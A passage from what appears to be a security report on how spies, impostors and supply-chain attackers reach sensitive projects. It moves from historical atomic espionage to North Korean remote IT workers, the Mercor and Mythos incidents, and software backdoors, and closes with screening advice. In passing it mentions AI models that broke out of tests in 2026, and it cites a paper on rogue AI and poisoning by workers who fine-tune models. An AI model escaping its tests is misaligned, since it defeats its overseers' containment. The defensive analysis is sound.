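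British officials withheld what they did know. Reynolds quotes Major Garrett of MI5, who wrote of Fuchs in 1944 that "it would not appear desirable to mention his proclivities" to the Americans. Garrett had also argued that Fuchs was safer in America, where he would find it harder to meet communists. Because the Americans received Britain's conclusion without the doubts behind it, they could reasonably infer that Britain had investigated Fuchs and found nothing, when it had an unexamined report about him and had decided to accept the risk.

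The United States also relied on British assurances for Allan Nunn May, who gave Soviet intelligence uranium samples and a written report, and Bruno Pontecorvo, who disappeared into the Soviet bloc in 1950. Nobody had proved that Pontecorvo spied before he left. When an organisation relies on a partner's vetting, any weakness in that vetting affects everyone the partner sends.

An American investigation might still have failed. Fuchs and Pontecorvo had spent most of their lives in enemy countries, where investigators could not make inquiries. David Greenglass, an army machinist who had joined the Young Communist League at 16, passed the project's own checks and also became a spy. Groves cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought him essential, although he knew about Oppenheimer's past communist associations and a senior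 counterintelligence officer suspected that the connection continued. The project also could not easily have turned the British away. Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the British Mission quotes Hans Bethe, the head of the theory division, as calling the mission's help "absolutely essential". But if the Americans had been told what MI5 knew, instead of receiving a bare assurance, they could have given Fuchs narrower work or watched him more closely.

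The Americans continued to accept allied clearances after the war. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the American programme, cleared Fuchs by letter for a second visit. In February 1950, after Fuchs's arrest, its general manager confirmed that it still accepted British and Canadian clearances. The FBI then suggested that the foreign service that cleared a person should send a written report on them, and that the person should fill in a questionnaire that the bureau could see. This would have given the Americans some evidence to judge for themselves. A company that accepts a staffing agency's word is in the same position as Groves, unless it can see what the agency asked and what answers it received.

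### What Fuchs passed on, and how codebreakers found him

In New York, Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the type of uranium needed for a bomb by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers. The Manhattan Project issued visitor passes that specified whom he could meet, what they could discuss and on which dates. He still learned nearly everything about the planned plant, because he had to calculate how fluctuations in gas flow would affect production. For this he needed the number and size of the stages, their temperatures and pressures, and the intended output.

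The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed letters from two people who had worked with Fuchs. Karl Cohen, who had directed the theoretical work at Columbia University, wrote that Fuchs could have reconstructed the whole programme from scattered pieces, since a few values largely determine the rest in a gaseous diffusion plant. Manson Benedict, who had led process development at Kellex, the firm that designed the plant, thought the information would have saved the Soviet Union years. He also wrote that none of the studies by Fuchs's British group had been vital to the plant's success.

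Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and stayed until June 1946. Bethe, his superior there, said that Fuchs "knew everything we did" and could read any of the documents on the hydrogen bomb. Harry Gold, an American courier, carried Fuchs's papers to Soviet officials. After returning to Britain, Fuchs became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's main atomic research centre, and kept passing on secrets.

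The congressional study estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass together had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Groves and Oppenheimer each thought that Fuchs alone might have advanced it by about a year. None of these estimates could draw on Soviet records, and the 18-month figure includes whatever Pontecorvo may have contributed.

The Americans had been trying to break Soviet codes since 1943 in a project called Venona. They could read some messages because the Soviets had been careless, and several from 1944 concerned a source codenamed REST. In August 1949 the FBI received a document that REST had handed over in June 1944. Its author was K. Fuchs, but that did not prove he was REST, and for a time investigators also suspected Peierls. Fuchs's name had also appeared in a captured German list of communists and Soviet agents, and in a notebook found in a Canadian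 spy case. According to Time's *Worse Than Murder*, four years passed between the Canadian discovery and his arrest.

MI5 intercepted Fuchs's letters and telephone calls but found nothing incriminating. It could not use the decrypted messages in court without revealing that the Allies were reading them. Jim Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, spent months gaining Fuchs's confidence, and in January 1950 Fuchs confessed. The National Archives, in the catalogue entry for his prosecution file, describes the confession as the sole basis for his conviction. On 1 March 1950 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

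### Closed plants and an open laboratory

The Manhattan Project relied heavily on *compartments*, bodies of information open only to named people who need them. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history, workers could have only the information their jobs required, and supervisors organised them in small teams that could not discuss each other's work. The army split up the blueprints of the production plants and had equipment made in one place and assembled in another. Managers divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that none could guess what the materials were for. At one plant, officials gave the workers a false but plausible explanation of what they were making.

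These rules greatly reduced the number of people worth recruiting. About 200,000 people took part in the three countries' atomic work, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union broad and vital information. A spy's education also limited what he or she could deliver. When a Soviet official asked Greenglass for a formula concerning the bomb's explosive lenses, Greenglass could not supply it.

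The scientists at Los Alamos worked under looser rules. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer let anyone read written material if it would help them work more effectively, and he did not regulate conversation beyond urging people to think before they spoke. He also introduced a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that it revealed too much about the wider project, and the two men compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians. Ben Diven, a physicist at the laboratory, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that Oppenheimer insisted participants could discuss everything there. Fuchs already worked inside the laboratory, which used two fences, military guards and mail censorship to guard against outsiders.

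Openness had benefits, although nobody could measure them. Oppenheimer considered open discussion necessary for solving hard problems, and scientists elsewhere in the project complained about the lack of it. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that the country could have had the uranium for a bomb 18 months earlier if compartmentalisation had not kept the people who held the two halves of the answer from talking to each other. Another physicist, Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he thought the security policy made the work nearly impossible. Groves disagreed and thought compartmentalisation made people more efficient by keeping them on their own jobs. James Franck, who had also worked on the project, concluded in 1945 that the army had been right to insist on secrecy but that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

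Szilard's figure happens to match the 18 months that the congressional study attributed to the four suspected or proven spies. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and Szilard strongly opposed the policy, so they cannot establish whether secrecy was worth the harm it did. But they suggest that informed people thought secrecy could do as much harm as espionage.

Openness at Los Alamos also carried a security risk, because two spies who heard the same discussions could confirm each other's reports. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist there, was spying for the Soviet Union as well, and neither he nor Fuchs knew about the other's spying. The Department of Energy considers Hall's material an important confirmation of what Fuchs supplied. Confirmation matters to an intelligence service because a source may be inventing things or feeding it false information.

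Stricter rules at Los Alamos would not have solved the whole problem. Fuchs had already obtained the diffusion design under the compartment system, and according to Cohen's letter, Britain had not divided its own project in the same way, and British theorists worked on all parts of it. Cohen believed that by the end of 1943 Fuchs understood the American programme as a whole about as well as its most senior members did. Compartments can therefore fail when a partner has the same information but does not follow the same rules.

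The Americans handled one part of Fuchs's 1947 visit much better. When he went to the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, the Atomic Energy Commission specified in advance that he could see two instruments, both already described in a journal. A guard took him from the gate to the director's office, and he left after 70 minutes. The commission had again accepted a mistaken British clearance, but this time the mistake did little harm.

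### Philby and the Albanian landings

The Soviet Union learned about Venona while Fuchs was still free. The Department of Energy traces this to Kim Philby, an MI6 officer who had worked for Soviet intelligence since the 1930s. In October 1949, Philby became MI6's liaison officer in Washington, where he dealt regularly with the CIA and the FBI.

Through his post as MI6's liaison officer, Philby discussed operations with the CIA and counterintelligence with the FBI, and knew that the decrypted messages were being used to search for Soviet agents. American officials accepted him as the representative of an allied service, where he had a long record, and did not vet him themselves. MI6 had recruited him during the war, largely on the recommendation of people in its own social circle, and had not seriously investigated his communist friends at university. The arrangement lacked a limit on how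 many unrelated secrets one liaison officer could learn. Such a limit would have been awkward, since the two governments had created the post to share secrets.

Philby helped to coordinate an attempt to overthrow Enver Hoxha, the communist ruler of Albania. From 1949 Britain and the United States trained Albanian exiles and sent them into the country by boat, on foot and by parachute. Albanian forces killed or captured many of them, some soon after they arrived, and no general uprising followed.

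The British writer Nicholas Bethell, who interviewed survivors, blamed Philby above all in *The Great Betrayal* (1984). Philby had the opportunity, and in his memoirs he openly expressed satisfaction at the result. Later writers with access to declassified CIA files, such as Albert Lulushi, gave more weight to poor security among the exiles. Recruiters found men in refugee camps in Italy and Greece, where Albanian informers could watch who disappeared for training. Rival exile politicians talked about the plans. The regime also controlled the villages the men returned to and could punish relatives who sheltered them.

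The dates help to separate these explanations. Philby had only just taken up his post when the first party landed in October 1949, although London had told him about the operation before he left. He lost his access in mid-1951, and the landings kept failing for more than two years afterwards. In the later stages, Albanian security forced a captured radio operator to send messages that lured in more men, much as the Germans had done to SOE in the Englandspiel. Philby could not have supplied current details of those missions, though his earlier reports may have taught the Albanians what to expect. The operation would probably have failed even without his treachery. It may still have led to the deaths of particular men, but nobody can say how many without fuller Soviet and Albanian records.

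An investigator today may be inclined to blame a failed operation on a spy who had access to it. If the CIA had concluded in 1951 that Philby was the only leak, it would have had good reason to resume the landings with the same exiles and camps.

Suspicion fell on Philby in May 1951, when two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to the Soviet Union. Both were Soviet agents, and Burgess had been living in Philby's house in Washington. The CIA refused to work with Philby any longer, and MI6 made him resign but had no proof that would stand up in court. In 1955 the foreign secretary told Parliament he had no reason to conclude that Philby had betrayed his country. Philby fled to Moscow in 1963.

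### Boyce, Snowden and a stolen login

Fuchs and Philby came from allied governments, but spies can also come from the companies a government hires. In 1974, Christopher Boyce, aged 21, became a clerk at TRW, a Californian aerospace company that worked on spy satellites for the CIA. His father, a former FBI agent, had a friend at the company. Boyce soon began working in a secure vault, where he handled secret messages and the settings for the machines that encrypted them. He smuggled out material, and his friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold it to the Soviet embassy in Mexico City.

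Boyce had passed a government background investigation and held a high-level clearance. He told a Senate subcommittee in 1985 that the investigators had never interviewed his friends, who would have given a very different picture of him. He also described heavy drinking in the vault. His account should be treated with some caution because it shifts part of the blame to the company, but he clearly did remove secret material repeatedly without anyone stopping him. TRW did not supervise the vault effectively or reliably check what its staff took out. Neither TRW nor the CIA discovered the theft. In January 1977 Mexican police arrested Lee outside the Soviet embassy for behaving oddly and found film of secret documents on him.

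Edward Snowden worked in Hawaii for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, as an employee of two contractors, first the computer company Dell and then the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. As a systems administrator, he could access far more files than his job required him to read. He had first obtained his top-secret clearance for a job at the CIA, and a private company had carried out its most recent renewal. In 2013 he gave a large number of secret documents to journalists.

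Snowden was a leaker, and nobody has shown that a foreign service had recruited him when he took the files, although he later settled in Russia. His case is relevant because a recruited administrator could have used the same access. The main missing control was a requirement for a second person to take part in sensitive actions. The NSA later announced this requirement for certain actions by administrators, such as copying data to portable devices. Its monitoring also failed to detect the copying in time, and the public learned about it from newspapers.

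Intruders breached the US Office of Personnel Management with the username and password of an employee who had done nothing wrong. The employee worked for KeyPoint Government Solutions, a company that carried out background investigations for the government. From May 2014 the login gave the intruders access to the network where the office kept its records on people who had applied for security clearances. The password was enough to get in because the office did not require everyone who connected to give a second proof of identity, such as a smart card. The office was already dealing with another intruder, whom it removed in late May, but it missed the one using the KeyPoint login. Its staff discovered the second intrusion in April 2015 with the help of security tools they were testing.

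The theft also made later recruitment easier. Applicants for a clearance list their debts, past drug use, foreign contacts and relatives abroad so that the government can judge whether somebody might pressure them. A hostile service that has the forms can use them to choose whom to approach and how.

### What five cases can show

The cases differ widely in how long the access lasted and how it came to light.

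| Case | Route in | Time undetected | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Assurance from an allied government | Nearly eight years | Decrypted Soviet messages, then a confession |
| Philby | Liaison post for an allied service | Less than two years in Washington, after about nine in MI6 | Flight of two other Soviet agents |
| Boyce | Employee of a contractor | Less than two years | Chance arrest of his partner in Mexico |
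| Snowden | Employee of contractors | About a year | His own disclosure to journalists |
| Office of Personnel Management | Login stolen from a contractor | Nearly a year | The office's own security staff and tools |

Only the last victim found the penetration by monitoring its own systems. Part of the reason may be that nobody in 1944 could search a log of the documents Fuchs had read. The kind of attack may also matter, because intruders who work through a network leave traces on it, while Fuchs read papers he was allowed to see and met Gold away from work.

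A single case is enough to show that a cleared person may not be safe, that an ally's assurance cannot replace inquiry, or that a valid login does not prove who is using it. The cases also show that several such failures can coincide, as they did with Fuchs, where a weak check, a withheld doubt and wide access each made the others worse.

The well-known spy cases cannot show how well vetting works because, like the histories of the false undergrounds, they leave out everyone whom a check turned away. They also leave out spies whom investigators caught early. The Manhattan Project's investigators uncovered about 100 instances of espionage, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. In 1943, project investigators and other agencies identified employees of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory who were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed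 them, and the army drafted those it could and posted them where it could watch them. Few people remember these cases, and a reader who knew only about Fuchs would think the project's counterintelligence was much worse than it was.

The times in the table don't show how long a typical penetration lasts, because the longest ones may still be undiscovered. The five cases also don't show which routes are most dangerous, because nobody knows how many allied scientists, liaison officers and contractors had similar access and never misused it.

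It is also easier to name a missing control after the event than to choose one beforehand. A rule requiring two people to be present would have hindered Boyce and Snowden but done little to stop Fuchs, who could remember what he read. Each control would also have burdened thousands of honest people, who do not appear in the famous cases.

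## Recorded cases at AI developers and software companies

North Korea runs what is probably the largest current scheme for placing people in foreign companies under false names. Its skilled IT workers pose as citizens of other countries to get remote work, and the state uses their pay to fund its nuclear weapons and missiles. Most of them seem to want only the salary, but some have also stolen data, and a worker with a company laptop and login can read the same files whatever his motive.

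On 31 July 2026 eleven governments published a joint warning about the scheme. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) lists them as Japan, the United States, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. North Korea's foreign ministry called the warning "a stereotyped political accusation", according to The Star's *North Korea condemns US and allies' cyber threat warning* (2026). This denial is hard to believe because people who had helped the workers pleaded guilty in the American court cases.

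### False names, borrowed homes and invented employers

Many workers register on job platforms with images of other people's identity documents and then do the work themselves, according to the FBI's copy of the alert (2026). Realtid's *Presterade bäst på bolaget*, a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, adds that some take over dormant LinkedIn accounts or pay the owners for access, and use AI to disguise their faces in video interviews. When companies tightened their hiring, the workers began sending other people to the interviews in their place. The eleven governments warn that these stand-ins now even meet clients in person. A company that insists on a meeting therefore still needs identity checks to establish that the person it met is the one doing the work.

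The worker also needs an address in the employer's country, because employers send out laptops and a laptop that connected from China or Russia would attract attention. A *facilitator* in that country receives the laptop, keeps it running at home and lets the worker control it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of such laptops a laptop farm.

The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that Christina Chapman helped North Korean workers obtain jobs at 309 American companies, including a large television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million for her and North Korea. Chapman kept company laptops at her home in Arizona, labelled each with the company and false identity it belonged to, and shipped 49 devices abroad,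 some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Agents seized more than 90 laptops when they searched her home in October 2023. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

Prosecutors said that the workers in the Chapman case often got their jobs through temporary staffing companies or other contracting firms. A client that hires this way may never see an identity document because it relies on the agency to check one, much as the Manhattan Project relied on Britain to vet Fuchs.

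Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two Americans living in New Jersey, set up shell companies so that remote IT workers would appear to belong to established American firms. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the companies, with names such as Hopana Tech and Independent Lab, had bank accounts but no employees or business. Kejia Wang supervised at least five facilitators, who kept hundreds of laptops in their homes. From about 2021 to October 2024, the scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans, reached more than 100 companies and earned North Korea more than $5 million. It cost the victims at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. In April 2026 the department announced prison sentences of nine years for Kejia Wang and nearly eight for Zhenxing Wang.

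Each scheme brought in about $50,000 per company, less than an American programmer usually earns in a year. Many of the jobs were presumably short or part-time, so a large company would have had little reason to notice any one of them in its accounts.

Links to the North Korean state are well documented. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. In a separate civil complaint over more than $7.74 million in laundered money, the US Department of Justice described Chinyong, a company that answers to North Korea's defence ministry and employs delegations of IT workers abroad. However, the people convicted in the Chapman and Wang cases were facilitators, and eight others indicted in the Wang case were still at large in April 2026, so less is known about who instructed the workers and whether they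 also had intelligence tasks.

### From salaries to theft and extortion

Some workers have used their jobs to steal money or code. In June 2025 the Justice Department charged four North Koreans who had allegedly joined technology companies under false names, won their employers' trust and taken hundreds of thousands of dollars in virtual currency, as ABC News' *Justice Department charges 4 North Koreans with posing as IT workers* (2025) reported. The FBI warned in January 2025 that other workers, after their employers discovered them, had demanded money for not publishing source code they had copied, and that some had published it. A worker may therefore have copied everything he could open before his employer dismisses him.

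The Wang scheme also produced a confirmed theft from a company that works on AI. Between about 19 January and 2 April 2024, one of the conspirators abroad, a North Korean worker, used a company laptop to steal technical files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files were marked as subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology. The US Department of Justice described the theft when it announced the prosecution in June 2025, but it has not named the contractor, said who received the files or mentioned a trained model among them. The case does not show that a hostile service sent the worker to get the files.

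CIO Dive reported, citing a charging document, that one of the American facilitators was on active duty in the US military and held a Secret clearance. Nobody has said that the facilitator used the clearance in the scheme.

According to Realtid, the workers have particularly sought jobs in AI and machine learning. These jobs pay well and can be done from home, so the workers' interest does not necessarily mean they are after AI secrets. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security company Nisos got inside one such group. Nisos began with a fake applicant for an "AI architect" job and traced him to a US laptop farm with about 40 devices.

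Employers may be satisfied with an infiltrator's work. Realtid quotes Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group, who had to tell a client that one of its employees was a North Korean operative. The client asked whether Collier was completely sure, because the man was one of its best employees. The sponsors of the false undergrounds made a similar mistake when they took good results as a sign of loyalty.

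No leading AI developer appears to have confirmed hiring a North Korean worker in this way. Realtid reports that Amazon has stopped thousands of suspected operatives from getting jobs since April 2024. AI developers pay more than most employers, so operatives have very likely applied to them or to the agencies that supply their workers.

### The breach at Mercor

The best-known breach at a supplier to AI developers happened at Mercor and did not involve a false worker. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data.

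The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a free software package that lets a program use AI models from many different companies. They obtained a maintainer's login and used it to publish two malicious versions of the package. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, which draws on reporting by SecurityWeek, says the versions were available for only about 40 minutes. Many companies install updates to such packages automatically, so a malicious version can reach them even in that short time.

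It is unclear who carried out the attack and what they took. Someone using the name of Lapsus$, a group known for data theft and extortion, claimed to have the material, and Tom's Hardware puts the alleged amount at about four terabytes. But GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to another group, TeamPCP. Mercor has not confirmed the full extent of the loss, and nobody appears to have presented evidence that a state was involved.

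Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its projects but began examining whether its private training data had leaked, and Anthropic also reviewed its exposure. Mercor had worked for all three competitors, so a thief who reached all their projects could have learned what each was trying to teach its models. To protect itself, a developer would have to know which software Mercor relies on or limit the confidential data it gives Mercor. Checking Mercor's experts would not prevent such a breach, since the attackers did not need any of them.

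### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It restricted access because attackers could use the same ability. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that an unauthorised group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

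Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had so far found no breach outside the vendor's environment and no sign that its own systems were compromised. Anthropic did not name the vendor, and it is unclear from its statement whether its own monitoring had detected anything before Bloomberg asked. No result of the investigation appears to be public.

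The remaining details come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as summarised by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The users belonged to a private Discord group that looked for unreleased AI models. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had some access through that job. The group also had information that other hackers had stolen from Mercor about how Anthropic had arranged its earlier models, and used it to guess correctly where the new model was located.

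These users were hobbyists, not a hostile intelligence service. Underhill (2026) reports in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that they described their aim as exploration and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. An intelligence service would have had good reason to avoid such exposure. Tom's Hardware reports that they used the model only for simple tasks such as building websites. They reportedly could use the model but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route.

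Several publications reported the same account within days, but most were repeating Bloomberg, so their agreement does not confirm it. Tom's Hardware writes that the contractor's worker gave colleagues access to the model, while Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, describes the users as members of the Discord community. Underhill quotes a security executive, Shane Fry, who said that the users had reportedly only needed to change a model's name. Fry did not claim to have investigated the incident. If he is right, the contractor's login already worked for Mythos, and the group only needed to know the model's name.

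Whichever version is correct, the reported route combined a contractor's legitimate login, Mercor material describing past practice, and a guess that took little effort, each of which looks fairly harmless alone. A developer that asked only whether each supplier had leaked a secret could have missed the danger, because the information came from Mercor and the access came from a different source. The Mercor thieves and the Mythos users were also different people, which suggests that stolen information about a developer can reach groups with quite different aims, and could reach a state in the same way.

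David Lindner, a security officer whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the roughly 40 approved companies probably had access to Mythos. He also claimed that if a random group of users could reach the model, China must already have it. The incident shows that a capable intelligence service could probably have got in by the same route, but it gives no evidence that one did.

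AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a single-source online report from October, describes a separate intrusion at Anthropic later in the year. Researchers at a group called Cathedral reportedly used an AI agent to get into the company's internal systems. Anthropic reportedly confirmed that the researchers had seen some sales, personnel and IT data, including job offers and internal messages, but no source code or model weights. It had noticed some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and it closed the access the same day. The researchers' report to Anthropic suggests they meant no harm. A hostile intelligence service could use details of people's pay and job offers to help decide whom to approach, as it could with the security forms from the Office of Personnel Management.

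### Poisoned software

The attack on Mercor was one of several in which intruders reached companies through free software that thousands of firms use. The people who maintain such software are often unpaid and usually have no contract with the companies that depend on it. A company whose computers automatically download and run their code gives them access, even though nobody there has decided to do so.

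On 31 March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a library that programs use to communicate over the internet. OpenAI disclosed that an automated process that signed its Mac applications had downloaded and run one of these versions. The process had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have made malware look like an OpenAI product, so the company replaced the certificate and asked users to update their applications. It reported no evidence that anyone had taken user data or intellectual property, or altered its software.

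The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google's threat intelligence group attributed the Axios attack to UNC1069, a North Korean hacking group. As in the LiteLLM case, the attackers had taken over a maintainer's account. Their code installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. If the attribution is right, code planted by a North Korean group ran inside OpenAI's systems. Nothing suggests that the group targeted OpenAI specifically, since anyone who installed the library while it was compromised would have run the same code. Outsiders can check less of the evidence behind a company's attribution than they could in a trial.

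Becoming a maintainer of a software project takes more patience than stealing a maintainer's login. It took someone more than two years in the case of XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained the tools in his spare time. In 2021, a volunteer using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements.

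In 2022, other accounts with little or no previous history complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to let someone else help run it. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases. The people who complained may have been working with Jia Tan, or one person may have been behind all the accounts, but nobody has proved either.

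Jia Tan inserted a backdoor into the versions released in February and March 2024. It would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected computers through their remote login service. Jia Tan hid most of the harmful code in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it appeared only in the finished packages, not in the public copy of the source code that a reviewer would normally read.

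Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the XZ Utils backdoor while investigating why logins to one of his test machines were taking about half a second longer than usual. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then, the affected versions had reached mainly test releases of Linux, not the stable releases that most companies run. If the backdoor had gone unnoticed for a few more months, it might have reached a very large number of servers, including those of AI developers.

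The person or people behind Jia Tan remain unknown. Many security researchers suspect a state, because the backdoor was skilfully made and few criminals would spend years on a single attack. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they do not identify a particular country. The name and the apparent working hours prove little, since the attacker could have chosen both.

A background check on Jia Tan would have been unusually difficult because the volunteer's record was mostly real, useful work. Like the safe border crossings of Operation Trust, this work was evidence of competence more than loyalty. The complaints that pushed Collin to share control were also not independent evidence about Jia Tan if they came from the same source.

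### An employee for comparison

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, provides the clearest public example of large-scale theft from an AI developer, although he was an employee rather than a contractor or outside collaborator. In 2022 and 2023 he copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account. The material described the chips, networks and software that Google used in its data centres to train large AI models. While still at Google, he worked with one Chinese technology company and founded another. Another employee scanned Ding's badge at an American office while he was in China, to make it seem he was at work. The laptop farms similarly hid where the North Korean workers were.

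In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to it. The government need not have asked for the theft, so the conviction does not show that a Chinese service had recruited him. Ding took algorithmic insights and hardware designs, not model weights. A staffing-agency engineer with the same permissions could have copied the same files.

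### Grading the cases

The table below excludes the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke out of tests. A state link counts as proven if a conviction or guilty plea supports it. Without either, it counts as suspected if investigators have named a state or think a state was likely involved.

| Case | State link | Outsider or employee | What was taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's laptop farm | Proven, North Korea | Remote workers under false names, many through staffing firms | More than $17 million, mainly in pay |
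| AI defence contractor, 2024 | Proven for the scheme; no proof that the state ordered this theft | Remote worker under a false name | Restricted technical data |
| Virtual currency thefts, charged in 2025 | Alleged by US prosecutors, North Korea | Remote workers under false names | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| XZ Utils, 2021–2024 | Suspected, no country established | Outsider, a volunteer | Nothing known |
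| Mercor, 2026 | None shown | Supplier, attacked through a maintainer's login | Company and user data, full extent unconfirmed |
| Axios and OpenAI, 2026 | Suspected, North Korea | Outsider, whose account the attackers took over | Nothing, according to OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | None; hobbyists | A contractor's worker and others | Use of the model, according to Bloomberg |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | Intent to benefit China proven; recruitment not shown | Employee | Thousands of pages of trade secrets |

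No hostile intelligence service is publicly known to have taken the weights of a leading AI model through an outsider. Three cases come closest. A North Korean worker took technical data from the defence contractor, but apparently no model. The Mythos users gained access to a leading model through a contractor, but they did not work for a state and did not take the weights. In the Axios attack, a suspected state group got its code into OpenAI's systems, but the company found no theft.

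The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. If it does find out, it has commercial reasons to say little, and a government that learned of the theft through its own spies might ask the developer to keep quiet. The thief could run the model in private or use it to improve another one, and outsiders might not notice.

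The cases in the table are also of a kind that tends to become public. North Korea's workers had to collect wages, so they left behind bank transfers, tax records and rooms full of laptops. The people who claimed the Mercor data wanted attention, and the Mythos users showed their access to a reporter. An intelligence service that wanted only model weights would have no wages to launder and no reason to publicize its access.

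The absence of a publicly known theft is more reassuring if such thefts usually become public. To use invented figures, someone might initially put the probability that a hostile intelligence service has stolen a leading model's weights through an outsider at 20%. If they think one in five such thefts would be publicly known by now, the absence of a public case lowers that probability only to about 17%. If they think half would be known, it falls to about 11%. The absence would be stronger evidence if developers could reliably detect the copying of their weights and had to disclose it.

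## Screening people and firms before they get access

Screening works much better against false identities than against real people who later misuse their access. The North Korean workers got their jobs because employers had not established who they were, while the contractor's worker in the Mythos case reportedly had a real job and a valid login. A developer should know which kind of intruder a check can catch before relying on it. The steps below are in the order a developer would take them.

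### Rank the role by what it reaches

An agency engineer who edits training code needs a stricter check than an expert who writes chemistry questions in a web browser. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes five sensitivity levels for people, based on their access to the most important models and infrastructure. People at the lowest level go through baseline checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the top two levels, investigators interview people and their referees. The proposal is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI developers.

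Pay and job titles are poor guides to a role's sensitivity. Martin and Mercer (2025) point out in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach defenders against rogue AI systems, that models tend to be fine-tuned by poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown. Such a worker may be unable to copy anything valuable but still able to poison a model. Developers should therefore rank each role twice, by what the person can read and by what they can change, and base screening on the stricter result.

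Ranking people by their access doesn't catch anyone by itself, but without it a developer tends to check everyone lightly, including the few dozen people who could do the most damage. A person's rank also has to change when their access does. If a labeller becomes a team leader who can see other customers' projects, the stricter check should come before the new permissions.

### Prove identity

*Identity proofing* means confirming that a claimed identity exists, that it belongs to the applicant, and that the applicant is the person who then does the work. It catches impostors and has to come before any background check, because checking a stolen identity turns up the victim's history instead of the applicant's.

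In 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff in security, hired an impostor for a software job. It had interviewed him four times by video, compared his face with the photograph he had supplied, and run a background check, which came back clean. The identity he used belonged to a real American, and the photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the deception only when his work laptop began loading malware. It reported that he had not accessed any of its data.

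In a July 2026 alert, which the FBI also published, eleven governments try to close these gaps. They urge online job platforms to examine identity documents strictly and require in-person interviews. They advise companies that hire or buy services to be wary of anyone who refuses video meetings, offers to work for less than the market rate, asks for payment in cryptocurrency, or seems to be several people sharing an account. An honest freelancer might do one of these things, so the governments treat a combination of signs as the reason for suspicion. They also warn that language models can now hide the clumsy phrasing that used to expose some applicants.

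The FBI's January 2025 warning advises employers to complete as much of the hiring and onboarding as possible in person. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a law firm's guide for employers (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), recommends asking unscripted questions about where the applicant claims to live, and calling referees on numbers the employer has found itself. *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud*, a guide from another law firm (Fisch, Junck and colleagues), suggests checking that the name on the bank account matches the identity documents.

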